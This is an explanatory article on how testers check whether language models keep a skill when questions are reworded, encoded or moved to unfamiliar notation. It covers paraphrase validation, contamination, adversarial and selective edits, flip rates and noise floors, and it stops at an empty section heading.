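# Testing whether AI models keep a skill when the question is reworded or the field is unfamiliar

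## What do these tests try to find out?

Language models are the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. Researchers and developers measure them mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The score is the share of questions the model gets right. A high score does not guarantee success on other questions, so testers reword the questions and check whether the model still answers correctly, or they test the same skill in a field, language or notation that the model has probably met less often.

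A tester can reword an arithmetic problem or put it in unfamiliar notation. Suppose the original problem is "A baker fills six boxes with eight rolls each and then sells fifteen rolls. How many rolls remain?" The answer is 6 × 8 − 15 = 33. A reworded version might be "Fifteen rolls have gone from a bakery that started the day with six boxes of eight. How many does it still have?" This gives the same information, so the answer is still 33. To make the notation unfamiliar, the tester might provide a key in which *tol* means 6, *ket* means "times", *mar* means 8, *vun* means "minus", *bis* means 1 and *rop* means 5, and then ask the model to work out "tol ket mar vun bis rop". The answer is again 33, but the model has almost certainly never seen arithmetic written this way.

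If a model solves the original question but fails the reworded version, its answer depended on the wording. If it solves the question in any English phrasing but fails in the invented notation, its skill did not transfer to unfamiliar material. A model can have either weakness without the other. Dependence on wording affects anyone who asks a question in their own words, while poor transfer affects people who work in fields that the model's training barely covered.

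*Semantic Deception* (De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) tests models on unfamiliar notation. Each prompt held a table assigning a new symbol to every digit and operator, followed by an addition of numbers with three to five digits. In the plainest version, the symbols were meaningless strings of letters. In the most misleading version, they were words that formed a request, so that "what is the capital of France , answer in one word" stood for 34825 + 6071. The plainest version tests unfamiliar notation alone, whereas the wording of the most misleading one could also lead the model to answer the wrong question, so a failure there could come from either the notation or the wording. The four models tested, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, are long out of date, but the design is still useful. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025)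 describes a neater way to isolate the effect of notation, which is to keep a number puzzle the same and change only whether its operators are written with familiar or unfamiliar signs.

### Changes that should move the answer

Rewording the baker's problem should not change the answer, but replacing six boxes with seven should change it to 41. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) apply this distinction to language software in a testing method called CheckList, which adapts a technique that software engineers use on programs whose correct output is hard to specify. In an invariance test, the tester makes a change that should not affect the output and checks that the output stays the same. In a directional expectation test, the tester makes a change that should shift the output in a particular direction and checks that it does.

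Their examples came from software that rates whether a tweet about an airline is positive or negative. Replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet should not change the rating, and adding "You are lame." should not make it more positive. When they ran such tests on Google's commercial service in late 2019, changing place names changed the rating in 20.8% of cases, and adding a negative phrase made it noticeably more positive in 34.6%. The tests could use unlabeled tweets because each one checks how two outputs relate, which doesn't require knowing the right answer to either.

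That convenience has a price. A program that replied "33" to every question would pass every invariance test ever written. Directional tests catch it, which is why the two belong together. Arithmetic allows a stricter version, because the tester can compute exactly where the answer should go. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) describes an automatic procedure that changes the quantities in a word problem, keeps the chain of reasoning and recalculates the answer. Applied by hand to the baker, the possibilities look like this:

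| Change to the problem | Correct answer | What a failure might mean |
|---|---|---|
| Same facts in other words | 33 | The answer depends on wording |
| An added remark that the shop has two windows | 33 | Irrelevant detail distracts the model |
| Seven boxes instead of six | 41 | A remembered answer, or a slip in arithmetic |
| The baker "bakes fifteen more" instead of selling fifteen | 63 | The model follows the usual pattern of such problems |
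| Invented notation with a key | 33 | The skill does not transfer, or the model misread the key |

The last column uses "might" because a wrong answer usually has more than one possible cause. Much of the work in this field is ruling causes out.

### From a score to a capability

A benchmark's questions stand in for a far larger set that the tester cannot ask, and people infer a model's capability from its score on that sample. *New Report*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions. Generalized accuracy is performance across the wider population of similar questions, and it is less certain because a different sample of questions would have given a different score. On one set of hard science questions, some pairs of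 models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Suppose a model gets 90 out of 100 questions right. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 percentage points, so a 95% interval for generalized accuracy runs from about 84% to 96%. This calculation assumes that the questions are a fair draw from the population of interest. If they resemble the training data more closely than later use does, the interval is centred in the wrong place, and adding more questions of the same sort won't fix it. Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out that even questions kept out of training often share the training data's biases, because they come from the same source. For example, a model that correctly answers 95% of familiar questions and 60% of unfamiliar ones scores 91.5% on a test where 90% of the questions are familiar. For a user whose questions are familiar only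 40% of the time, the same model is right 74% of the time.

The underlying issue is what psychologists call construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a test can fall short because it leaves out part of the capability or because something irrelevant to the capability influences the result. Researchers reword questions to look for irrelevant influences, and they move the skill to a new field to look for parts of the capability that the original test left out.

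Both failures matter more when a test is named after a broad ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were the capability itself. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) warns that if a benchmark is called a test of "reasoning", readers will assume the model has everything that usually comes with reasoning in a person. A person who can multiply six by eight in a bakery can also do it in a shipyard, but whether a model can do the same has to be tested.

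### How training creates an emphasis

The reason is how developers make these models. They first train the model to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing. This gives it broad but uneven coverage, with plenty of English and computer code but little on subjects few people write about. They then usually train it on examples of good answers. A further stage is reinforcement learning, which Barber and Denain describe based on interviews with 18 people in the industry for the research institute Epoch AI in early 2026. In their account, the model attempts a task, a grader (usually automatic) scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to favour whatever scored well.

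The method depends on the grader. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, a short program can compare the model's final number with the right one. For code, the grader runs the program against a set of tests. No such check exists for wise legal advice or a tactful letter. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the same point, and adds that checkable rewards usually capture only a narrow notion of quality, so developers still need human judgements for subjective tasks. In common versions of the method, the model learns by comparing several attempts at one task, so it learns nothing from that task if all the attempts fail or all succeed. Developers therefore want many tasks at graded levels of difficulty, which are easy to produce in mathematics and programming.

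By the end of 2025, the researcher Andrej Karpathy was calling reinforcement learning on checkable rewards the new major stage of training, and his examples were mathematics and code puzzles (quoted in Willison, 2025). Few developers reveal how much of this training goes to each subject, but JetBrains, which makes programming tools, has done so for its small model Mellum 2. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) breaks down the roughly 259,000 reinforcement-learning prompts for the version that reasons at length before answering: 28% mathematics, 22% code, 21% following instructions, 13% reasoning puzzles, 12% using tools and 4% knowledge. The knowledge share covers physics, biology, chemistry, the humanities and several other subjects. JetBrains kept it small because it had found that too many multiple-choice questions could harm the model's ability to follow instructions. A company that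 sells to programmers may emphasise code more than others do, so the exact shares may not hold for the largest models. However, Barber and Denain's interviews suggest that bigger laboratories also emphasise code and mathematics, which one researcher described as the "most plentiful" material.

The fields that training emphasizes are also changing. Interviewees expected rapid growth in training on office work, such as filing expense reports and building spreadsheets, and one thought that training on mathematics might be shrinking. So a field that is unfamiliar in one year's test may be common in the next year's training.

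### Contamination, distribution shift and saturation

Three terms describe ways in which a test and a model's training can be badly matched. The simplest is contamination, which means that test questions, or close copies of them, are in the training data. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, compare it to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by working through the questions and the other by having seen the answer key. They use the word more broadly than most, to also cover the documents from which someone wrote the questions, later events that revealed the answers, answers that a model looks up during the test and, most relevant here, new questions that follow a familiar pattern. A newly written problem about a baker, boxes and rolls, for example, is still a very old type of problem. They argue that keeping the test secret protects only against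 leaks of the questions themselves.

Distribution shift is a difference between the kinds of examples a model was trained on and the kinds it is tested on. It makes a test less similar to the training data, whereas contamination makes the test too similar. A shift is not a defect in a test, since anyone measuring transfer creates one deliberately. The user in the earlier example, whose questions are mostly unfamiliar, encounters one every day.

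Saturation is the point at which the best models score so near the maximum that a test no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured it on 60 benchmarks by comparing the gap between the first and fifth models with the uncertainty in their scores. Saturation was high or very high on 29 of them. Their index treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so some of those 29 could be tests where the leading models are all stuck at the same middling level. If a saturated test was sound, the models may have mastered the task. But a score of 98% alone doesn't show whether a model has mastered the task or has become familiar with the format, which is a large part of why researchers test models with changed questions.

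### What an outsider can know about the training data

All of this would be easier if testers could look up what a model had seen in training. One copy of a question is enough to prove it was in the training data, but proving it was absent requires searching all the data, which nobody outside the company can do for most leading models. The Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of openness and found a mean of 41, down 17 points in a year, with training data among the persistently opaque areas. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a model run, but still scored 32 and 26.

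Even when a model's training data are public, it is hard to be sure that a test question is new to the model. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for examples that match a test question in substance but share few of its words. They covered all of the later training stages but only a 1% sample of the initial text. They found at least one match for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a set from the programming contest site CodeForces. Several standard filters for removing test questions, applied together, would have caught 11% of the CodeForces matches and under 1% of the MBPP ones. Finding a match for every MBPP problem is less alarming than it sounds, because the exercises are elementary (one asks for a function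 that flattens a nested list) and any large body of code will contain similar ones. But this also suggests that, for common skills, there may be no question that a model hasn't already seen in some form during training.

Without the training data, an investigator can try to infer from a model's behaviour whether it has seen a test, for example by checking whether the test's text is suspiciously predictable to the model. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tried three such methods on 25 models and got the right verdict in 201 of 335 cases. One method needs a comparison set that matches the suspect set but that the model has certainly not seen. Small differences in style or difficulty between the two sets could produce a false sign of exposure.

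A finding of "no evidence" is also hard to interpret. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) gives a formula for how much contamination an audit could miss. For an audit with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting contamination, the smallest contaminated share it can detect is roughly 2.49 / (*e*√*m*), where *m* is the number of questions checked and *e* is the gap between the detector's average scores on seen and unseen questions, divided by the spread of its scores on unseen ones. With *e* = 0.5 and 400 questions, that is about a quarter of the benchmark, so a test with one question in ten leaked would probably pass as clean. The formula is only a guide, and the paper's experiments showed it to be unreliable for small audits.

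For closed models, testers often have to record contamination as "unknown", as Angulo and colleagues put it. Testers who want unfamiliar material use proxies, such as questions written after the training data end, languages with little text online, or newly invented notations. These make earlier exposure unlikely but don't rule it out. "Tol ket mar vun bis rop" is surely new as a string of words, but decoding a message with a key is a very old kind of puzzle, and developers now train models on thousands of puzzles. For example, the 13% of the Mellum 2 prompts labelled "reasoning" come from a library that automatically generates logic puzzles, sequences and simple games.

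## How can a question be reworded without changing what it asks?

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) treats a change as preserving meaning if the correct answer stays the same and the question still contains the information needed to reach it. Under this rule, a question full of typing errors is the same question as long as a reader can work out what it asks. The model's input may still be quite different, because models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a stray space or letter can split a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. *perturber* (Tran, 2026), a free tool from IBM, lists 68 changes, most of which alter the tokens but keep the meaning the same for a human reader.

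Applied to the baker's problem, six kinds of change look like this, from the mildest to the most severe:

| Kind of change | The problem afterwards |
|---|---|
| Spacing and typing errors | A baker fils six boxes with eight rolls each and thensells fifteen rols. How many rolls remian? |
| Answer order and format | The original text, with the options "33, 48, 63, 23" rearranged as "63, 23, 33, 48" |
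| Paraphrase | After packing eight rolls into each of six boxes, a baker sells fifteen. How many rolls are left? |
| Irrelevant text | A baker, whose shop has two windows, fills six boxes with eight rolls each and then sells fifteen rolls. How many rolls remain? |
| New names and numbers | A florist fills seven vases with nine tulips each and then sells twenty tulips. How many tulips remain? |
| Reversible encoding | A rekab sllif xis sexob htiw thgie sllor hcae dna neht slles neetfif sllor. woH ynam sllor niamer? |

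A model that fails the version with typing errors may have misread a word or copied the errors into its answer. On a programming test, Romanou and colleagues found that models copied split words from the question into their code, which then would not run even though the logic was right. The errors also must not alter words the problem depends on, since one extra letter turns "eight rolls" into "eighty rolls". The error rate matters too, and Brittlebench's default, a 50% chance of a typing error in each word, is much higher than most people's.

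If rearranging the options changes the answer, the model probably favours a position or a letter. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues) showed that changes this small can alter the ranking of models. Some changes to the options also alter the task. One version of a test called *LANTERN* (2026) replaces the correct option with "None of These". A model can often solve the original by picking the most plausible number, but in this version it has to work out the correct answer, 33, and notice that it is missing, so a failure may not be due to the wording.

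A paraphrase can change the vocabulary, the sentence structure or both. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) uses separate procedures for synonyms and syntax, so a fall in score can be traced to one or the other. Added text must be plainly irrelevant to test for distraction. If a question asks how many rolls there are and adds that three are burnt, readers may reasonably disagree about whether those three count.

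Changing only the names leaves the answer at 33. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) uses 341 pairs of school word problems that differ only in the characters' names, and another 336 pairs to test number formats, such as "$5" against "5 dollars". The florist's problem also has new numbers, so it is strictly a different question, though it takes the same steps to solve. A tester can produce thousands of such questions from a template, "*a* containers with *b* things each, *c* sold", whose answer is always *a* × *b* − *c*. The new numbers should be about as easy as the originals, because a model is more likely to make a mistake on 67 × 89 than on 6 × 8.

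Encoding the question is the most severe change because the model has to decode the text before it can start on the problem. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) applies encodings and other changes of text format to mathematics problems. A tester can tell decoding errors from arithmetic errors by having the model write out the decoded text first.

### Checking that the question is still the same

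The strangest-looking variants are the easiest to verify. For the encoding, a script reverses each word again and compares the result with the original, character by character. For the template, a script calculates the new answer from the new numbers. These checks don't detect questions that make no sense. For example, if the template draws six boxes of eight rolls and sixty sales, the script will record −12 as the number of rolls left.

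No script can undo a paraphrase, so testers often use an entailment model, which estimates the probability that one text follows from another. Suppose a paraphrase reads "A baker fills six boxes with rolls and then sells fifteen." This follows from the original, so a test in that direction lets it through. But the original doesn't follow from the paraphrase, which has lost the eight rolls per box, and a test in the reverse direction catches the omission. *Consensus Measures for Unstructured Biomedical Text Annotations* (2026) combines the two directions into one estimate that texts *a* and *b* are equivalent:

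P(*a* ≡ *b*) = √( P(*a* ⇒ *b*) × P(*b* ⇒ *a*) )

With probabilities of 0.98 and 0.10, the estimate is 0.31. A plain average would be 0.54, which would make the faulty paraphrase look borderline.

Entailment tests don't detect changes in difficulty. "A baker fills six boxes with eight rolls each, 48 in all, and then sells fifteen" is logically equivalent to the original, because six eights are 48, but the model no longer has to do the multiplication. Paraphrases written by a model may make questions easier in less obvious ways. When GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases for Romanou and colleagues, most models' scores barely fell and some rose. The models may cope well with paraphrase, or GPT-4o may have put the questions into standard language that is easier for other models. Human annotators' ratings of these paraphrases were in the top two of five grades about 98% of the time, but ratings of quality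 can't show which explanation is right.

Another common check is to ask a language model whether the two questions are interchangeable. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to write the paraphrases, then filter out those that share 80% or more of their words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then answers yes or no to whether the questions are interchangeable, and an entailment model has to give a score of at least 0.75 in both directions. Because the same model writes and judges the paraphrases, it may approve its own misreadings, so the researchers also tried requiring a second judge to agree. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, an average of 8.4 paraphrases per question had passed the original checks. Adding GPT-5 as the second judge reduced this to 7.3, while adding GPT-5.4-mini reduced it to 4.4. The main findings held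 with either judge, but the size of the gap means that at least one of them misjudged many paraphrases.

Judges also make plain mistakes. Tran lists examples that the judge Llama-3.3-70B rated as having kept their meaning, and one of them changes "What is the capital of France" to a question beginning "Why did the capital of France". A judge will also approve a text that has barely changed. In a comparison of paraphrase writers in *Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B had the highest rate of preserved meaning, 98.7%, largely because it tended to produce near-copies. To catch near-copies, Tran also measures edit distance, roughly the share of characters that differ.

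Human annotators are supposed to catch changes in meaning that automatic checks miss. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) reports that three people independently judged 328 reworded instructions before anyone ran a model on them. The annotators belonged to the research group, so the researchers did not tell them which verdict would favour the benchmark. The researchers kept the nine pairs of original and reworded instructions that the annotators flagged.

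Faghih and colleagues had five annotators judge about 1,250 pairs, and the annotators agreed with the automatic checks in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the benchmark. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports 97% to 98% agreement on 1,072 pairs. However, its counts for three benchmarks are identical to those of Faghih and colleagues, so the two papers probably report the same judgements, and the second doesn't independently confirm the first. Both figures measure how often a person agreed with the software, not how often people agreed with each other.

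Even 92% agreement is less reassuring when a single wrong answer fails a question. If the remaining 7.6% on GSM8K were all bad paraphrases, scattered at random, a question with eight paraphrases would have a 47% chance of including at least one. The second judge raised agreement to about 97.7%, which would lower that chance to 17%.

Brittlebench probably overstates how often its riskiest changes (typing errors, deleted small words, merged words and split words) preserve the question. It reports a preservation rate of 99.8%, based on GPT-5 judging 2,400 pairs and finding five in which the change had damaged the question, for instance by breaking up "greater than". But on a smaller sample, human verdicts matched GPT-5's only 94% of the time. Since GPT-5 almost never reported damage, most of the disagreements must be cases where people saw damage that it had missed. By human standards, the rate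 for these four changes is probably nearer 94%.

People can also check whether two versions ask the same thing by answering both. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical triage, had clinicians judge original and reworded patient cases, and kept only the cases where the majority verdict stayed the same. The models still did worse on the reworded versions, which is good evidence that the wording was responsible. It isn't conclusive, because different questions can have the same answer. For example, a question about seven boxes of eight rolls with 23 sold also has the answer 33.

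### Typical wordings and the worst wording

Suppose a tester has a hundred sound paraphrases of the baker's problem, and a model fails five of them. If the tester draws paraphrases at random, the failure rate will be about 5%. This estimates the average case, which is what a typical user would experience if users phrase things as the paraphrases do. The tester could also search for paraphrases that make the model fail, which is called adversarial testing and estimates the worst case.

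A simple search works as follows:

1. Start with a question that the model answers correctly.
2. Generate candidates, for example by replacing one word at a time with a near-synonym.
3. Discard any candidate that fails the equivalence checks.
4. Give the rest to the model, and stop if it gets one wrong.
5. Otherwise, keep the candidate that most reduced the model's probability of giving the right answer, and repeat from step 2 with that candidate.
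6. Give up after a set number of candidates, which is the search budget.

This is a greedy search, because it always follows the single best candidate, and it can miss failures that need two changes at once. *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example* (2026) demonstrates this on software that infers a program from a few examples. In 30 tasks where corrupting two examples changed the program but corrupting one did not, greedy search never succeeded. A beam search, which kept the 32 best candidates at each step, succeeded every time. Guidance also matters. In *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026), a guided search for errors made by meeting assistants had a finding rate of 7.1%, compared with 2.9% when probes were chosen at random.

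Trying more paraphrases can only add to the failures found. If each new paraphrase independently has probability *p* of breaking the model, the probability of at least one failure in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a model that fails 5% of paraphrases, this probability rises from 23% after five attempts to 64% after twenty and 99% after a hundred, though the model itself hasn't changed. A worst-case failure rate therefore can't be interpreted without the search budget, and two models' rates are comparable only if both were tested with the same budget and search method.

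Yu and colleagues trained a small model to write paraphrases that cause other models to answer incorrectly. The model received no reward if a judge, DeepSeek-V3, decided that a paraphrase had changed the question's meaning, and it received extra reward if the paraphrase led another small model into a factual error. They then tested the paraphrases on larger models, using only questions that each model had originally answered correctly. On a set of simple factual questions, a single paraphrase caused GPT-5 to answer incorrectly 9.9% of the time. With five paraphrases per question, at least one caused an error on 26% of questions. If the errors had been independent, that figure would have been 41%, so either some questions are much more sensitive to rewording than others or the five paraphrases were often alike.

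Training made the paraphrase writer better at causing wrong answers. On another benchmark, a single paraphrase turned 55% of the correct answers from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B wrong, compared with 34% before the training. Part of that increase arose because 87% of the trained writer's paraphrases passed the meaning check, compared with 65% of the untrained writer's. A more serious problem is that DeepSeek-V3 both guided the training and checked the results, so the writer may have learned to change the meaning in ways that DeepSeek-V3 misses. Any strong search for paraphrases that cause errors tends to find such changes, because altering a question's meaning is an easy way to get a wrong answer.

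An auditor can search for a paraphrase that makes a model fail and miss one that exists. *Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation* (2026) therefore sets two budgets, one for searching for a failure and one for a statistical test on fresh random paraphrases if the search finds none. The fresh sample lets the auditor make a claim about typical wordings. For example, if a model doesn't fail on any of 60 independent paraphrases, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate on paraphrases of that kind is below about 5%.

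### Edits that break only one model

A search can also aim at one model and deliberately spare the others. Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, state the condition formally. Let *Q* be the original question, *Q′* the edited one and *y* the correct answer. The target model *T* and every reference model *R* must satisfy:

*T*(*Q*) = *y*, *T*(*Q′*) ≠ *y*, and *R*(*Q*) = *R*(*Q′*) = *y*

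In one experiment, an ordinary search for damaging word substitutions lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy from 59% to 47% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. It also lowered the accuracy of two reference models by 5 or 6 points each. With the added condition, Mistral-7B's accuracy fell about as far, to 46%, but one reference model stayed level and the other gained 2 points.

*Selective Perturbations as a Diagnostic for Benchmark-Based LLM Comparisons*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a search that accepts a small edit to a question only if it changes the target model's answer and leaves the reference models' answers unchanged. The targets were Google's Gemma-3-12B, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, and the questions came from MMLU's development set. Target accuracy fell by 38 to 44 percentage points, while no reference model lost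 more than 4 points.

The reference models were stable partly because the search rejected edits that disrupted their performance. Models not used in the search provide better evidence, and they lost at most 10 points, so at least 28 points of each target's drop were specific to that target. Smaller experiments showed the same pattern on a harder science test, between models of the Gemma family, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the target. None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026, so the size of the effect may not carry over to those models.

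Not every edit preserved the meaning. The researchers inspected the edits by hand and found that those that made Qwen3.5-9B fail were more often crude substitutions that corrupted a key technical term. Gemma-3-12B tended to fail after milder changes, such as near-synonyms, a shift in formality or different capital letters. Gemma's fall in score is therefore better evidence of dependence on wording, whereas some of Qwen's may reflect damaged questions that the other models still answered correctly.

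This means that whoever chooses the wording can influence which model scores best. The study also found edits that selectively improved a target model's score, so a developer could in principle use such edits to favour its own model. A tester can also bias a comparison by accident, by collecting wordings that one model failed on and then using them to compare it with a rival. To avoid this, testers can choose random variants before seeing any results, or search against every model separately with equal budgets. The study doesn't measure how often an ordinary benchmark happens to favour one model in this way, because its edits came from a search designed to find them.

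## Can accuracy stay the same while the answers change?

Suppose a model answers 200 questions and gets 150 right. A tester then rewords every question without changing its meaning, and the model again gets 150 right. Its accuracy is 75% both times, but these may not be the same 150 questions:

| | Right after rewording | Wrong after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| **Right originally** | 138 | 12 |
| **Wrong originally** | 12 | 38 |

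The model has lost 12 correct answers and gained 12. Each of these changes is a flip, and 24 flips in 200 questions make a flip rate of 12%. Accuracy stays the same because the losses and gains cancel out. The flips still matter to users, since a person whose question is among the 12 losses doesn't benefit from a gain on somebody else's question.

### Testing whether losses outnumber gains

Now suppose there are 15 losses and 5 gains, so accuracy falls from 75% to 70%. The model answered the same questions both times, so the two scores are not independent. If they came from separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.5 points, and a 5-point fall could easily be due to chance. Here, the model got the same result twice on 180 questions, so only the 20 flips help show which wording is harder.

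McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, treats each flip as the toss of a coin. If the rewording makes no difference on average, a flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss, and the number of losses *b* among *b* + *c* flips follows a binomial distribution with probability ½. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5, in either direction, is 4.1%. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) describes this exact two-sided version, which its researchers used to compare a Yiddish language model with Llama-3.1-8B word by word. McNemar's original shortcut is to calculate

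(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (15 − 5)² / 20 = 5

and compare the result with 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level. By either method, there is some evidence that the new wording is harder for this model.

With 12 losses and 12 gains, the same test detects no change in accuracy, although 12% of the answers flipped. A tester therefore needs both the flip rate, which measures how many answers changed, and the test, which checks whether accuracy changed. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, give an example from two compressed versions of Llama-3.1-8B, which run faster because they store some numbers less precisely. Their flip rates against the uncompressed model were nearly equal, at 8.7% and 9.0%. The first version had lost no accuracy, but the second had lost 0.8 points, and across about 25,000 questions its losses outnumbered its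 gains by far more than chance would explain.

Pairing also makes small differences easier to detect. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Two models that each solve about half of the problems must differ by about 11 points before an unpaired test can tell them apart. Comparing them problem by problem reduces this to 8 points. Also averaging many answers to each problem reduces it to between 2 and 4 points, because a model's answer to the same question often varies between attempts.

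### Asking the identical question again

Chatbots usually pick each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness is used, and at temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token. Even then, the same question can get different answers, because computers round numbers as they calculate and the rounding errors depend on the order of the additions. That order can vary with the hardware or with the other requests a server is handling. A tiny difference can change which token is most probable, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

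Kübler and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B twice with exactly the same command, and 1.3% of its results flipped between runs. Changes that should make no difference in theory, such as running the model on another type of chip, flipped up to 2.8%. Testers need to know this noise floor to judge how many flips are due to rewording. If rewording flips 12% of answers, most of that is due to the wording if asking the same question again flips 2%, but not if it flips 10%.

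The floor matters even more when a tester starts with only the questions that the model got right, as researchers often do when they search for damaging paraphrases. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time. Even if it was right on the first attempt, it will be wrong 20% of the time when asked again in the same words. Since the tester has left out every question that the model first got wrong, no gains can offset these losses, and random variation looks like damage caused by the paraphrase.

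Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, measured the noise floor on 150 tasks in which a model has to call the right software function with the right inputs. They ran each task ten times at temperature 0. Across those runs, the result changed on one task for Llama-3.1-8B, three for Llama-3.3-70B and four for Gemini 3.5 Flash. They then made four trivial changes to the request, such as removing extra spaces or adding a line that told the model to use the functions provided. Each model's accuracy stayed within about 2 points, but they report that the typical spread of task-by-task differences was 11 to 58 times larger than between identical runs.

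That ratio exaggerates the effect of wording because it compares the spread of results on single tasks with the spread of an average over 150 tasks, and averaging alone makes the second spread about twelve times smaller. A fairer measure is the share of tasks on which two runs disagree, which can be calculated from the published figures. For Llama-3.1-8B, two runs typically disagreed on about 2.7% of tasks when the wording differed and 0.1% when it was identical. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the shares were 3.4% and just over 1%. For Llama-3.3-70B, both were about 1%, so the trivial changes in wording had no more effect than asking the same question again.

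Some of the noise may come from the grader. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a language model that judged the same material twice, with identical instructions at temperature 0, gave the same verdict 93% to 97% of the time. The text of an answer can also change without a flip. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that identical prompts to GPT-4o-mini at temperature 0 produced distinct texts in about 24% of runs, but many of those texts could give the same answer.

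### Several wordings of each question

In a July 2026 study, Faghih and colleagues looked at flips as well as accuracy. They took questions from four benchmarks: SimpleQA (short factual questions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH-500 (harder mathematics). Each paraphrase followed a randomly chosen instruction, such as to reorder the clauses, switch between active and passive voice, or sound more casual or more polite. After filtering the paraphrases with the checks described earlier, they gave each original question and its paraphrases to 13 models, with randomness switched off.

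With several wordings of each question, there are at least five ways to calculate a score. For GPT-4.1, they gave these results:

| Measure | A question counts as correct if the model... | TruthfulQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | answers the original wording correctly | 76.3% | 38.3% |
| Average accuracy | (counts as the share of wordings answered correctly) | 73.7% | 37.4% |
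| Majority accuracy | is correct more often than it gives any other kind of result | 75.1% | 38.4% |
| Any-variant accuracy | answers at least one wording correctly | 85.7% | 49.2% |
| Strict accuracy | answers every wording correctly | 58.5% | 25.0% |

The first three measures nearly agree, while the last two are 27 points apart on TruthfulQA and 24 on SimpleQA. Faghih and colleagues call this difference the reliability gap. It grows with the number of wordings tried, as does the failure rate in a search for damaging paraphrases. If a model has an independent 90% chance of answering each wording correctly, its strict accuracy is 73% with three wordings and 39% with nine, while its any-variant accuracy is close to 100% either way. The paper gives two conflicting strict scores for GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, 70.0% and 87.2%, so the gap on that benchmark is uncertain.

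Across the models and benchmarks, accuracy usually changed by 0 to 5 points, and the largest change was a fall of 7.3. But the result on the original wording differed from the majority result on up to 23% of questions. On the two factual benchmarks, this includes switches between a wrong answer and no answer, which don't affect accuracy. For Qwen3-1.7B on TruthfulQA, the result differed on 23.1% of questions, while accuracy didn't change. Of the 385 questions, 22 went from correct to not correct and 22 went from not correct to correct, so the flip rate counting only these changes was 11.4%.

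On MATH-500, by contrast, the 23.3% for Qwen3-0.6B consists entirely of changes in correctness. Of 129 questions, 18 went from right to wrong when paraphrased and 12 went from wrong to right. If the paraphrases were no harder than the originals, a split at least this uneven would have a 36% probability under McNemar's test. There is therefore no good evidence that the paraphrases were harder, even though nearly a quarter of the results changed.

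The stronger models flipped much less. GPT-4.1 lost 17 and gained 13 of the 970 GSM8K questions, a flip rate of 3.1%. When GPT-5 also had to approve each paraphrase, GPT-4.1's rate fell to 2.0% and GPT-4.1-mini's halved, but Qwen3-0.6B's rose slightly, from 17.7% to 18.8%. Faulty paraphrases therefore probably caused a good part of the flips in strong models but few of those in weak ones. They may also explain why average accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3 to 6 points for every model, weak or strong.

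Faghih and colleagues didn't repeat the identical questions, so their study has no measured noise floor. A study needs one even with randomness switched off, as the reruns of Llama-3.1-8B showed. A floor of 1% to 3% would hardly affect the finding for Qwen3-0.6B, but it could account for most of what remains for GPT-4.1. All 13 models are also older (OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, Meta's Llama 3 and 3.1, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3), so the study can't show how often current models flip, though it is good evidence that stable accuracy can hide many flips.

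### Meaningless text before a question

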